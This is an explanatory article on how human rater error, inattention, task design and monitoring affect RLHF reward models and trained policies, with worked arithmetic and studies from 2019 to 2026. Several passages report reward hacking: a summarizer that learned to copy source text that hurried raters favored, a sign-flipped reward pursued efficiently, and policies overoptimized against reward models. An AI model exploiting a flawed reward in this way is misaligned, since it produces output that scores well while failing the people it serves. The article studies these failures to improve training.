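# The quality of human feedback in RLHF: rater error, inattention, task design and monitoring

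## From human ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns behavior into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to make that number large. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a helpful answer or a tactful refusal, so RLHF fits the rule to human judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two groups who independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons between behaviors in 2011. Researchers first used RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. It later became a standard stage in turning language models, which at first learn only to continue text, into assistants.

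Raters are the people who supply judgments by comparing responses to the same prompt. Papers also call them labelers, annotators or AI trainers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. The language model, called the policy in this role, is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### One comparison, start to finish

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, since political positions change (response A). Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma" (response B). The rater preferred response A.

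Raters only have to choose between two answers, which is far easier than writing an ideal one. This ease is much of the method's appeal, but each choice carries little information. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some interfaces let raters mark one answer as slightly or much better than the other, on scales of up to eight points, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

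Raters often rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. One careless ranking of nine can therefore put dozens of bad comparisons into the data. The comparisons within a ranking are also strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to train on each ranking as a unit.

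The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that returns a single number, the reward r. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The further r_A rises above r_B, the closer the probability comes to 100%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss that for each comparison is

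loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the untrained reward model happens to score the Zuma answer higher. With invented numbers, the arithmetic for this one comparison looks like this:

| | r_A (Ramaphosa) | r_B (Zuma) | P(A preferred to B) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| After training on many comparisons | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

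Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. In training, a comparison shifts that difference in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This value is 0.57 in the first row and 0.18 in the second. A comparison therefore has more effect when the model gave the recorded choice a low probability, even if someone recorded it the wrong way round.

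Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict raters' choices by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have.

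The last step, reinforcement learning, doesn't involve the raters. The policy, which has usually already learned to imitate answers written by people, responds to new prompts, and the reward model scores the responses. An algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. Its raters ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The rater's judgment about Zuma and Ramaphosa therefore affects the policy only through its effect on the reward model.

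Left to itself, the policy would drift towards any text that happens to score well, including text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference. The policy maximizes

average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

where the divergence is a standard measure (Kullback-Leibler) of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues give: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Say the reference model was equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, and the reward gap is 1.5 as in the table. With τ = 1 the trained policy favors Ramaphosa over Zuma by 82 to 18, exactly the odds the reward model attributes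 to the raters. With τ = 0.5 the split is 95 to 5. A weak penalty makes the policy exaggerate what raters prefer, and it exaggerates their errors by the same rule.

Training on human feedback can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters but no such training.

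Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each response's reward with τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

### Where human ratings are still used

Human comparisons are now used alongside other kinds of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies those fields as the main ones for automatically checked rewards. Most requests to an assistant have no known solution. For them, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which a judge, typically another language model,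 scores a response. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), checked rewards are reliable but need checkable outcomes, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but are opaque and need someone's preferences to learn from.

In AI feedback, a language model takes the rater's place. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that this removes the bottleneck of human labeling. People are still involved earlier in the process, because most rubric methods rely on criteria from human annotators or proprietary models, according to *C2* (2026).

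The large developers all still pay for human judgment or train on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports no meaningful change in the training section of the November card for the next version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of post-training, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that lets customers tune Gemini on their own comparisons. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Eight days later, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using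 AI to Train the AI* (2026) put the number of contractors helping to improve the company's models at "thousands and thousands".

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that many smaller teams use no human data because it costs so much to collect.

### What makes a rating bad

A rating is bad when it differs from the one the same rater would have given if they had read both responses carefully, applied the criteria as the instructions state them, and known what the question requires.

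Raters can get the South African question wrong in four ways. A rater may prefer the Ramaphosa answer but click the wrong button by mistake. A rater who clicks without reading is guessing, and will be right half the time. Someone who last followed South African politics in 2017 may read both answers closely and choose Zuma in good faith, without knowing enough to judge. And a rater who misreads the criterion and believes the task is to pick the most concise answer will also choose Zuma.

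Raters can easily misunderstand their task. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater who kept applying the first rule would have got many evaluation items wrong. The raters also had to infer each user's intent from the prompt alone.

Raters can also disagree honestly, without either making an error. Suppose both answers had named Ramaphosa, one in two words and the other with the advice to check recent sources. One rater might find the advice useful and another might find it tiresome. Training and supervision should not make them agree unless the developer decides which style it wants and writes that into the instructions. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as the ways in which raters differ. Of these, a difference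 in values is the one that quality checks should not remove. (A rater who has no opinion, but answers because an answer is required, is not clearly making an error or honestly disagreeing.) The basic Bradley-Terry model does not represent any of these differences, because it treats all comparisons as coming from one shared set of preferences.

The effect of rating errors on training depends heavily on whether they lean in one direction. Suppose careful raters would choose response A over response B 60% of the time, and a fifth of all ratings are bad. If the errors are random, so that the bad ratings are coin flips, A's share falls to 58%. A still wins, and more ratings make its lead clearer. If the errors are systematic, so that the bad ratings always go to the longer response, and B is longer, A's share falls to 48%. B then wins, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong result look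 more certain.

Slips and guesses cause mostly random errors, provided the responses are shown in random order. Misread criteria and missing knowledge tend to cause systematic errors, because an ambiguous instruction misleads many raters in the same way, and raters who cannot check an answer's substance judge it by surface features. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and a response's opening words among the features that sway raters, and warns that such biases pass easily into the final model.

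One common refinement of the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater a reliability number β, which multiplies the reward gap. At a gap of 1.5, a rater with β = 1 picks the better response 82% of the time, one with β = 0.2 does so 57% of the time, and one with β = 0 does so 50% of the time. This accounts only for random error, so no value of β describes a rater who reliably prefers the longer response. Liu and colleagues raise the further problem that the same rater may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

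### Agreement between raters

Most comparisons have no answer key, so the usual evidence of quality is the agreement rate, which is how often two judgments of the same item match. This rate means little without knowing how often the judgments would match by chance. Two raters choosing at random agree 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% of the time when there are four, so a 73% agreement rate is much more impressive on a four-option question than on a two-option one.

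Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, builds this correction in. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rater 1 chose A** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Rater 1 chose B** | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 33 = 73 items, so the observed agreement is 0.73. Rater 1 chose A 55% of the time and Rater 2 did so 52% of the time. Had they made those choices independently of each other, both would have said A on 0.55 × 0.52 = 28.6% of items and B on 0.45 × 0.48 = 21.6%, for a chance agreement of 0.502. Then

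kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.46

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For these two raters, it is a little under 0.5.

The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. InstructGPT's raters also marked whether each response contained violent content, which few did. Suppose two raters each answer "no" on 90 of 100 items, and they agree on 82 noes and 2 yeses. Their 84% agreement is higher than that of the raters in the table, but chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. Of the 18 items that at least one of them marked as violent, they agreed on only 2.

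Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since raters can agree because they share a misreading, or disagree only because their tastes differ. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters through the same vendors, but without the screening test that the main group had passed. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.55 and 0.45. This difference isn't enough to conclude that screening made the raters worse.

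An agreement rate allows a rough estimate of the flip rate ε, the share of comparisons recorded the wrong way round. If two raters err independently at rate ε, and differ only because of error, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this equal to InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% gives ε of about 16%. The true flip rate could be lower, since some of the disagreement surely reflected real differences of opinion, or higher, since errors that raters share do not show up as disagreement.

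## How far the quality of ratings decides the result

InstructGPT turned out well even though raters may have picked the worse response in roughly one in six of its comparisons. Three years earlier, another team at OpenAI had collected 60,000 human choices for a single summarization task, but the resulting model mostly copied from the source text. The copying resulted less from the number of bad ratings than from many raters making the same mistake.

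### Two summarization projects

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Freelancers from the data company Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers told them to mark down summaries that added information the text didn't contain, but gave them no instructions about copying.

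OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a model's own raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98% of those in its news summaries, were copied word for word from the source. Before training, those shares had been about 4% and 8%. The raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and 60 to 40 on news articles.

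The researchers disagreed with their raters, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI attributed the mismatch to raters wanting to work quickly, which they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Copied summaries weren't what the researchers meant by good ones, but the rule worked fairly well for raters whose instructions stressed accuracy, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, against 6 of 30 before training.

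Training ran while raters worked, so ratings had to come back within about half an hour. At that pace, the team often discovered a fall in rating quality only after a training run had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took on the Reddit posts again with much closer supervision. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, then trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. They sent out ratings in large batches, so nobody had to answer within half an hour. Raters now chose between two summaries, which means that the agreement rates of the two projects need correcting for chance before anyone compares them. The figures in brackets apply the same correction as kappa:

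| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Raters with researchers | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | 77 ± 2% (0.54) |
| Researchers with each other | 61 ± 5% (0.48) | 73 ± 4% (0.46) |

The 38% in the table above comes from the 2019 paper's appendix, which lists all the pairings; the main text gives 46%. On the corrected scale, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the judgments were probably about equally hard. The 2020 raters reached the researchers' level, while the 2019 raters fell far short of it. The 77% comes from one set of comparisons between summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. The average across all the training data was 73%, or 0.46 on the corrected scale, which is still level with the researchers.

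The 2019 appendix also contains some evidence about the kind of error involved, though the margins of error are too wide for it to be more than a hint. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers. Raters who shared a shortcut would produce this pattern. When freelancers picked the most cheerful continuation of a story, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the researchers 44% of the time. Independent slips would produce this result, because two error-prone raters should match each other less often than either matches a careful judge.

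The better summaries of 2020 may not be due to the better raters, because much else changed. The models were larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The team filtered the posts, limited the length of summaries and adjusted the reinforcement learning algorithm. Most importantly, the policy started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that start in one of their own runs, the share of copied sentences on Reddit posts was 6% instead of 71%. A better starting point could therefore have removed most of the copying without any change in the raters. Those raters would still have favored copying, since they preferred the copying model to the one from that run 80% of the time. Neither paper reports testing the 2020 setup with the 2019 ratings, which would separate the two causes.

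The 2020 raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, compared with 96% the year before. The two figures come from different selections of posts, but the drop still suggests that when the same pool of raters both trains and grades a model, a high score may only mean that the model has learned their habits.

### What random errors cost

Suppose careful raters would choose response A over response B with probability p, and each choice has the same chance ε of ending up recorded the wrong way round. A then appears as the winner either because a rater chose it and the record is right, or because a rater chose B and the record is wrong:

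observed preference = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Random flips at rate ε multiply A's lead by 1 − 2ε. The lead keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half, so the flips can't make the worse response win in the long run. But a smaller lead takes more data to detect. The sampling error of a share estimated from n comparisons falls in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting the reduced lead equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons.

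Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a result of the same form for a whole policy in *Provably Robust DPO*. With a loss corrected for a known flip rate ε, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of order 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. To keep that bound constant as ε rises, n must again grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Their proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that the starting model's responses cover the possibilities well, so the factor is only an approximate guide for planning.

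| Flip rate ε | Observed preference if the true one is 70% | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number suffices |

In the first row, A's share of the choices is 20 percentage points above an even split, and about 25 comparisons are enough to make that margin twice the sampling error. In the row for 0.4, the margin is only 4 points, and reaching the same confidence takes about 625 comparisons.

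Guessing does less harm than one might fear, because about half of the guesses are right by luck. A rater who guesses on 20% of items therefore flips only 10% of the choices. If η is the commitment rate, the share of items a rater judges with care, then the flip rate ε is (1 − η)/2 and the factor 1 − 2ε equals η. A rater with η = 0.8 must make 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many comparisons as a rater who makes no errors, and one who guesses on half the items must make four times as many. By the same formula, a flip rate of 16%, like the one estimated for InstructGPT, requires 2.2 times as many, which is expensive but something a company can afford.

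Even with more data, ordinary reward model training treats the observed preferences as correct, so flipped labels shrink the reward gaps it learns. At ε = 0.2, a true gap of 1.5 is learned as 0.8 and a gap of 3 as 1.2. No learned gap can exceed 1.39, because the observed preference can never exceed 80%. The ranking of responses stays the same, but much of the information about how far apart they are is lost. A dangerous answer and a clumsy one can end up almost the same distance below a good one. Training methods that correct for a known flip rate try to recover the true gaps.

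### Errors that lean one way

All of this assumes the same flip rate for every comparison, which is not true when raters share a mistake. Suppose raters get 10% of all comparisons wrong, but most of the errors fall on the one comparison in ten where a copied summary competes with a better paraphrase, and raters get 70% of those wrong. For those comparisons ε is above one half, so the lead changes sign, and a paraphrase that careful raters would choose 70% of the time gets only 42% of the recorded votes. The overall flip rate of 10% does not reveal this. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes noise to both cognitive errors and social biases, and describes it with a noise rate below one half. That assumption is reasonable for slips, but a social bias could easily violate it for the responses that the bias concerns.

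Training then strengthens the raters' preference. Suppose two summaries, one of them copied, are equally good and equally likely to come from the starting model, and hurried raters pick the copied one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the copied summary higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Under the objective in the previous section, the optimal policy favors copying by odds of 1.5^(1/τ) to 1, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The odds are 60 to 40 at τ = 1, the same as the raters', and about 58 to 1 at τ = 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues set their penalty at 0.05. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but this arithmetic explains how the share of copied sentences on Reddit posts could rise from 4% to 71% without a strong preference for copying among raters.

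The reward model can exaggerate a bias in the ratings even before the policy does. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. They had raters make small edits to improve a summary, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version and whether the reward model scored it higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

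(In 2019 a coding bug reversed the reward altogether, and the model pursued the reversed goal just as efficiently.)

### Experiments with deliberately flipped ratings

The formula predicts that errors do little harm at first but severe harm as they accumulate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested this on summaries and dialogue. To know which ratings were wrong, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on real comparisons and treated its ratings as correct. They then flipped a chosen share of those ratings, trained a 770-million-parameter model on the result using DPO, and used the large reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

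Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, an additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30. The trained policy still won more than half its contests at 45%, but at 50% it lost more than it won, because training on random labels moves a model away from its starting point in no useful direction. The curve has the shape expected from the factor (1 − 2ε)², which reduces a dataset's effective size to 16% of its nominal size at a flip rate of 30%, 4% at 40%, and 1% at 45%.

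Gao and colleagues also tried three kinds of noise: uniform flips, errors concentrated on close calls, and errors from blurred scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. None of them was biased towards a recognizable feature such as length or copying, so the result doesn't show that the kind of error is unimportant. The models were small even for 2024, and the same reward model supplied the correct preferences and judged the outcome, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large models and real raters.

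Later tests varied this approach. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the item, which is closer to how people err. Plain DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, got worse rapidly as the share of flips rose, while methods designed for noisy ratings held up better. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared training methods at 0%, 20% and 40% flips. By the formula, a dataset with 40% flips is only as useful as a clean one 4% of its size, and most of the difficulty lies between 20% and 40%.

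### Wrong answers in automatically checked training

Automatically checked rewards can have the same problem, because a person or another model supplied the known solution and may have got it wrong. Several groups had reported that such errors hardly matter. One group trained a model entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers.

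Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In other cases the checking program failed to recognize the same answer written differently. After they removed the correct answers, a model trained on the rest scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

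These percentages are not comparable with flip rates. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so flipping half the labels at random makes them no better than chance. An answer key can be wrong in many ways, and one that is half wrong still rewards correct answers on the other half. The wrong answers in this test were also far from random. The same base model had produced them, so it could easily produce them again. Its rewards were 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers, and the training reinforced its mistakes.

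Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of real human errors. They checked by hand 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original items than on the corrected ones. Only the quality of the annotations differed, so this is a cleaner test than the comparison between 2019 and 2020. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise did not reliably recover the loss. The result is evidence against the idea that large models are robust to human error, although it concerns answer keys rather than preferences.

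### How many ratings in public datasets are wrong

Preferences have no verified correct answers, so researchers estimate rating errors by finding where a model's predictions differ from the recorded ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, which fits a classifier to the data and flags items whose recorded label conflicts with the classifier's confident prediction. *RLTHF* (2025) counted the comparisons in which a trained model preferred the response that the rater had rejected.

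| Dataset | Who rated it | Flagged by Pan and colleagues | Reversed in *RLTHF* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% | |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% | |
| TL;DR | people | | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% | 25% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% | |

Most of the gap between 3.6% for HelpSteer and 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, may come from the format of the ratings rather than the care of the raters. Pan and colleagues model single responses, each with its own score, while HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. They count 321,600 samples in it, twice the roughly 161,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues report for its training set, so each comparison seems to have been split into two items, one labelled good and one bad. But a rejected response is often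 decent and merely worse than its rival, so a classifier that looks at it alone may well predict "good" even when the rater made no mistake. HelpSteer avoids this problem because its raters scored each response individually. No person rechecked the flagged items in any of the datasets, so the figures are best read as the share of labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

*RLTHF* provides a more practical check by reporting what happened after the suspicious ratings were reversed. A model trained on the original HH-RLHF comparisons beat its starting point only 51.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained after the reversal. On TL;DR, the dataset from the closely supervised project of 2020, reversing a fifth of the ratings raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. On HH-RLHF, the reversals must have corrected more errors than they introduced. On TL;DR, the corrections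 and new errors nearly canceled out, so the true error rate there is probably well below 20%, or the errors hardly affected the result.

Older estimates are higher. Gao and colleagues collected published noise rates of 19% to 37% for human ratings on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and put the usual range for alignment data at 20% to 40%. Noise here means disagreement with a reference judge, often an expert, so it includes some honest differences of opinion.

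### Is rating quality the bottleneck?

Chowdhury and colleagues call the dependence on high-quality preference data a bottleneck, and Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments. If that were true in general, removing the worst ratings should improve the model. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this, leaving out raters who agreed poorly with the researchers did not help the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence ratings made it worse.

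The arithmetic of random flips explains why. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from raters with a flip rate of 15%, and 20% from weaker raters with a flip rate of 35%. The combined flip rate is 19%, which makes the dataset worth as much as 38% as many perfect comparisons. Without the weaker raters, the remaining data is worth 39%, so the gain in quality and the loss in quantity almost cancel. Replacing the weaker raters with ones as good as the rest would raise the value to 49%, an improvement of more than a quarter. If the weaker raters were guessing on every item, dropping them would raise the value from 31% to 39%. The 2020 finding therefore supports keeping mediocre ratings that have already been collected, but not hiring mediocre raters. The team had also dismissed its lowest performers during the project, so there were probably few worthless ratings left to remove.

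The amount of data and the size of the model limited the 2020 reward models at least as much as rating error did. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% has the same effect as collecting 1.8 times as much data, which would raise accuracy by about one point. This estimate is rough, because the gain from extra data was measured with ratings of one particular quality. Still, a developer with ordinary levels of random error could gain as much from a larger reward model as from an expensive campaign to halve the error.

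Easy goals need even less. When raters judged how cheerfully a story was continued, they agreed with each other 38% of the time, or only 0.17 after the correction for chance. Yet with 5,000 of their choices, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model whose continuations raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 choices did no better. The summarization raters agreed with each other more and supplied 60,000 choices, but the model trained on them mostly copied. Paying for more ratings can offset random error at the levels these projects met, so "bottleneck" is a much better description of errors that raters share. No amount of further rating would have taught the 2019 model that copying was unwelcome.

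Even faultless ratings only cover the responses that raters saw. The 2019 project compared two policies, each trained using 60,000 ratings. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh samples of its own summaries to the one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's summaries, by 64% to 36%. The range of subjects covered seems to have mattered less. About two thirds of the posts in the 2020 data concerned relationships, yet the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model predicted raters' choices on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

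Training a policy too hard against a reward model can also make its output worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting model. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted quality kept rising, and in the end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Better ratings reduce a reward model's errors, but any model fitted to a limited set of comparisons will still misjudge some outputs, and a policy trained hard enough against it will end up producing them.

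A more accurate reward model often doesn't produce a better policy. Three earlier groups had noticed this, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. But the policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses, and if those are nearly equal, it has almost nothing to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy far more slowly than a much less accurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a substitute reward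 sometimes worked better than the true reward because it separated the responses more. Accuracy still matters, because the lower it is, the more easily a policy can raise its score without getting any better.

Pan and colleagues measured how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy. They flipped ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that a training method built for noisy ratings cut the reward model's error by about a third. The resulting policies were safer on all three tests, but only by 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

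The result on variance also matters for choosing which comparisons to collect. A reward model for an already capable policy has to separate that policy's good responses from its slightly better ones, and raters find those pairs the hardest to judge. When Stiennon and colleagues showed people two varied summaries from the same trained policy, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. After they discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore came from how they approached the task rather than from fixed differences in taste.

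## Designing the rating task

A developer can prevent some disagreements between raters by writing down in advance what raters should look for. Errors also depend on how the question is posed and on the order of the items. A good way to prevent these errors is to treat rating as an experiment. If something other than the quality of the two responses might change a rater's answer, the developer should hold it constant, vary it at random or at least record it.

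### The criterion

Raters need definitions of "helpful" and "harmless" that specify what to check. For example, a response might count as helpful if it does what the user asked and gets the facts right, and as harmful if it makes serious injury or crime more likely. The two criteria conflict whenever a request carries some risk, and without a rule for which comes first, each rater will invent one. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters such a rule but reversed it for the final evaluations. Either order is defensible as long as raters know which one applies. Under one simple rule, a response loses if it makes serious harm clearly more likely. Otherwise the more helpful response wins, with no credit for refusing.

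Raters will interpret even this rule differently until they see it applied. The most useful examples lie close to the boundary and differ in one detail:

| Request | Response A | Response B | Better response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I've lost my key. How do I pick the lock on my front door?" | Explains how to pick it | Refuses, suggests a locksmith | A, because the risk is small and A does what the user asked |
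| "How do I pick my neighbor's lock without leaving marks?" | Explains how to pick it | Refuses | B, because the user describes a break-in |
| "I've lost my key. How do I pick the lock on my front door?" | Gives instructions that would jam the lock | Refuses, suggests a locksmith | B, because neither is dangerous and a locksmith is more use than wrong instructions |

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that guidelines generally improve the data, but that introductory examples can anchor raters' later judgments. If every example ended in a refusal, raters might learn to reward refusals.

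Splitting the criterion into separate questions has limited benefit. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters judged some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such responses should score low on relevance, but they are no less fluent or detailed. Raters found it hard to judge these qualities separately from their overall impression. They also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall scores, which refusals affected most. A developer who cares about factual accuracy can't fully trust either an overall question or an added accuracy question, and should probably make checking the claims a separate task.

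The instructions should also specify whose preference the rater is reporting. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater who dislikes emoji, for example, needs to know whether to penalize them or to judge by what the user would have wanted.

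### Scores, comparisons and rankings

A score can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't. But scores depend on how each rater uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgments in both formats. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, so a 3 was above average for one expert and below average for another. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem, and they produced rankings closer to the group's consensus. Individual experts' correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

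Scoring responses one at a time and comparing them in pairs often give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), 13 crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs. With three workers' judgments combined for each item, the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats gave opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the 41.5% where both produced a winner. They agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced each answer.

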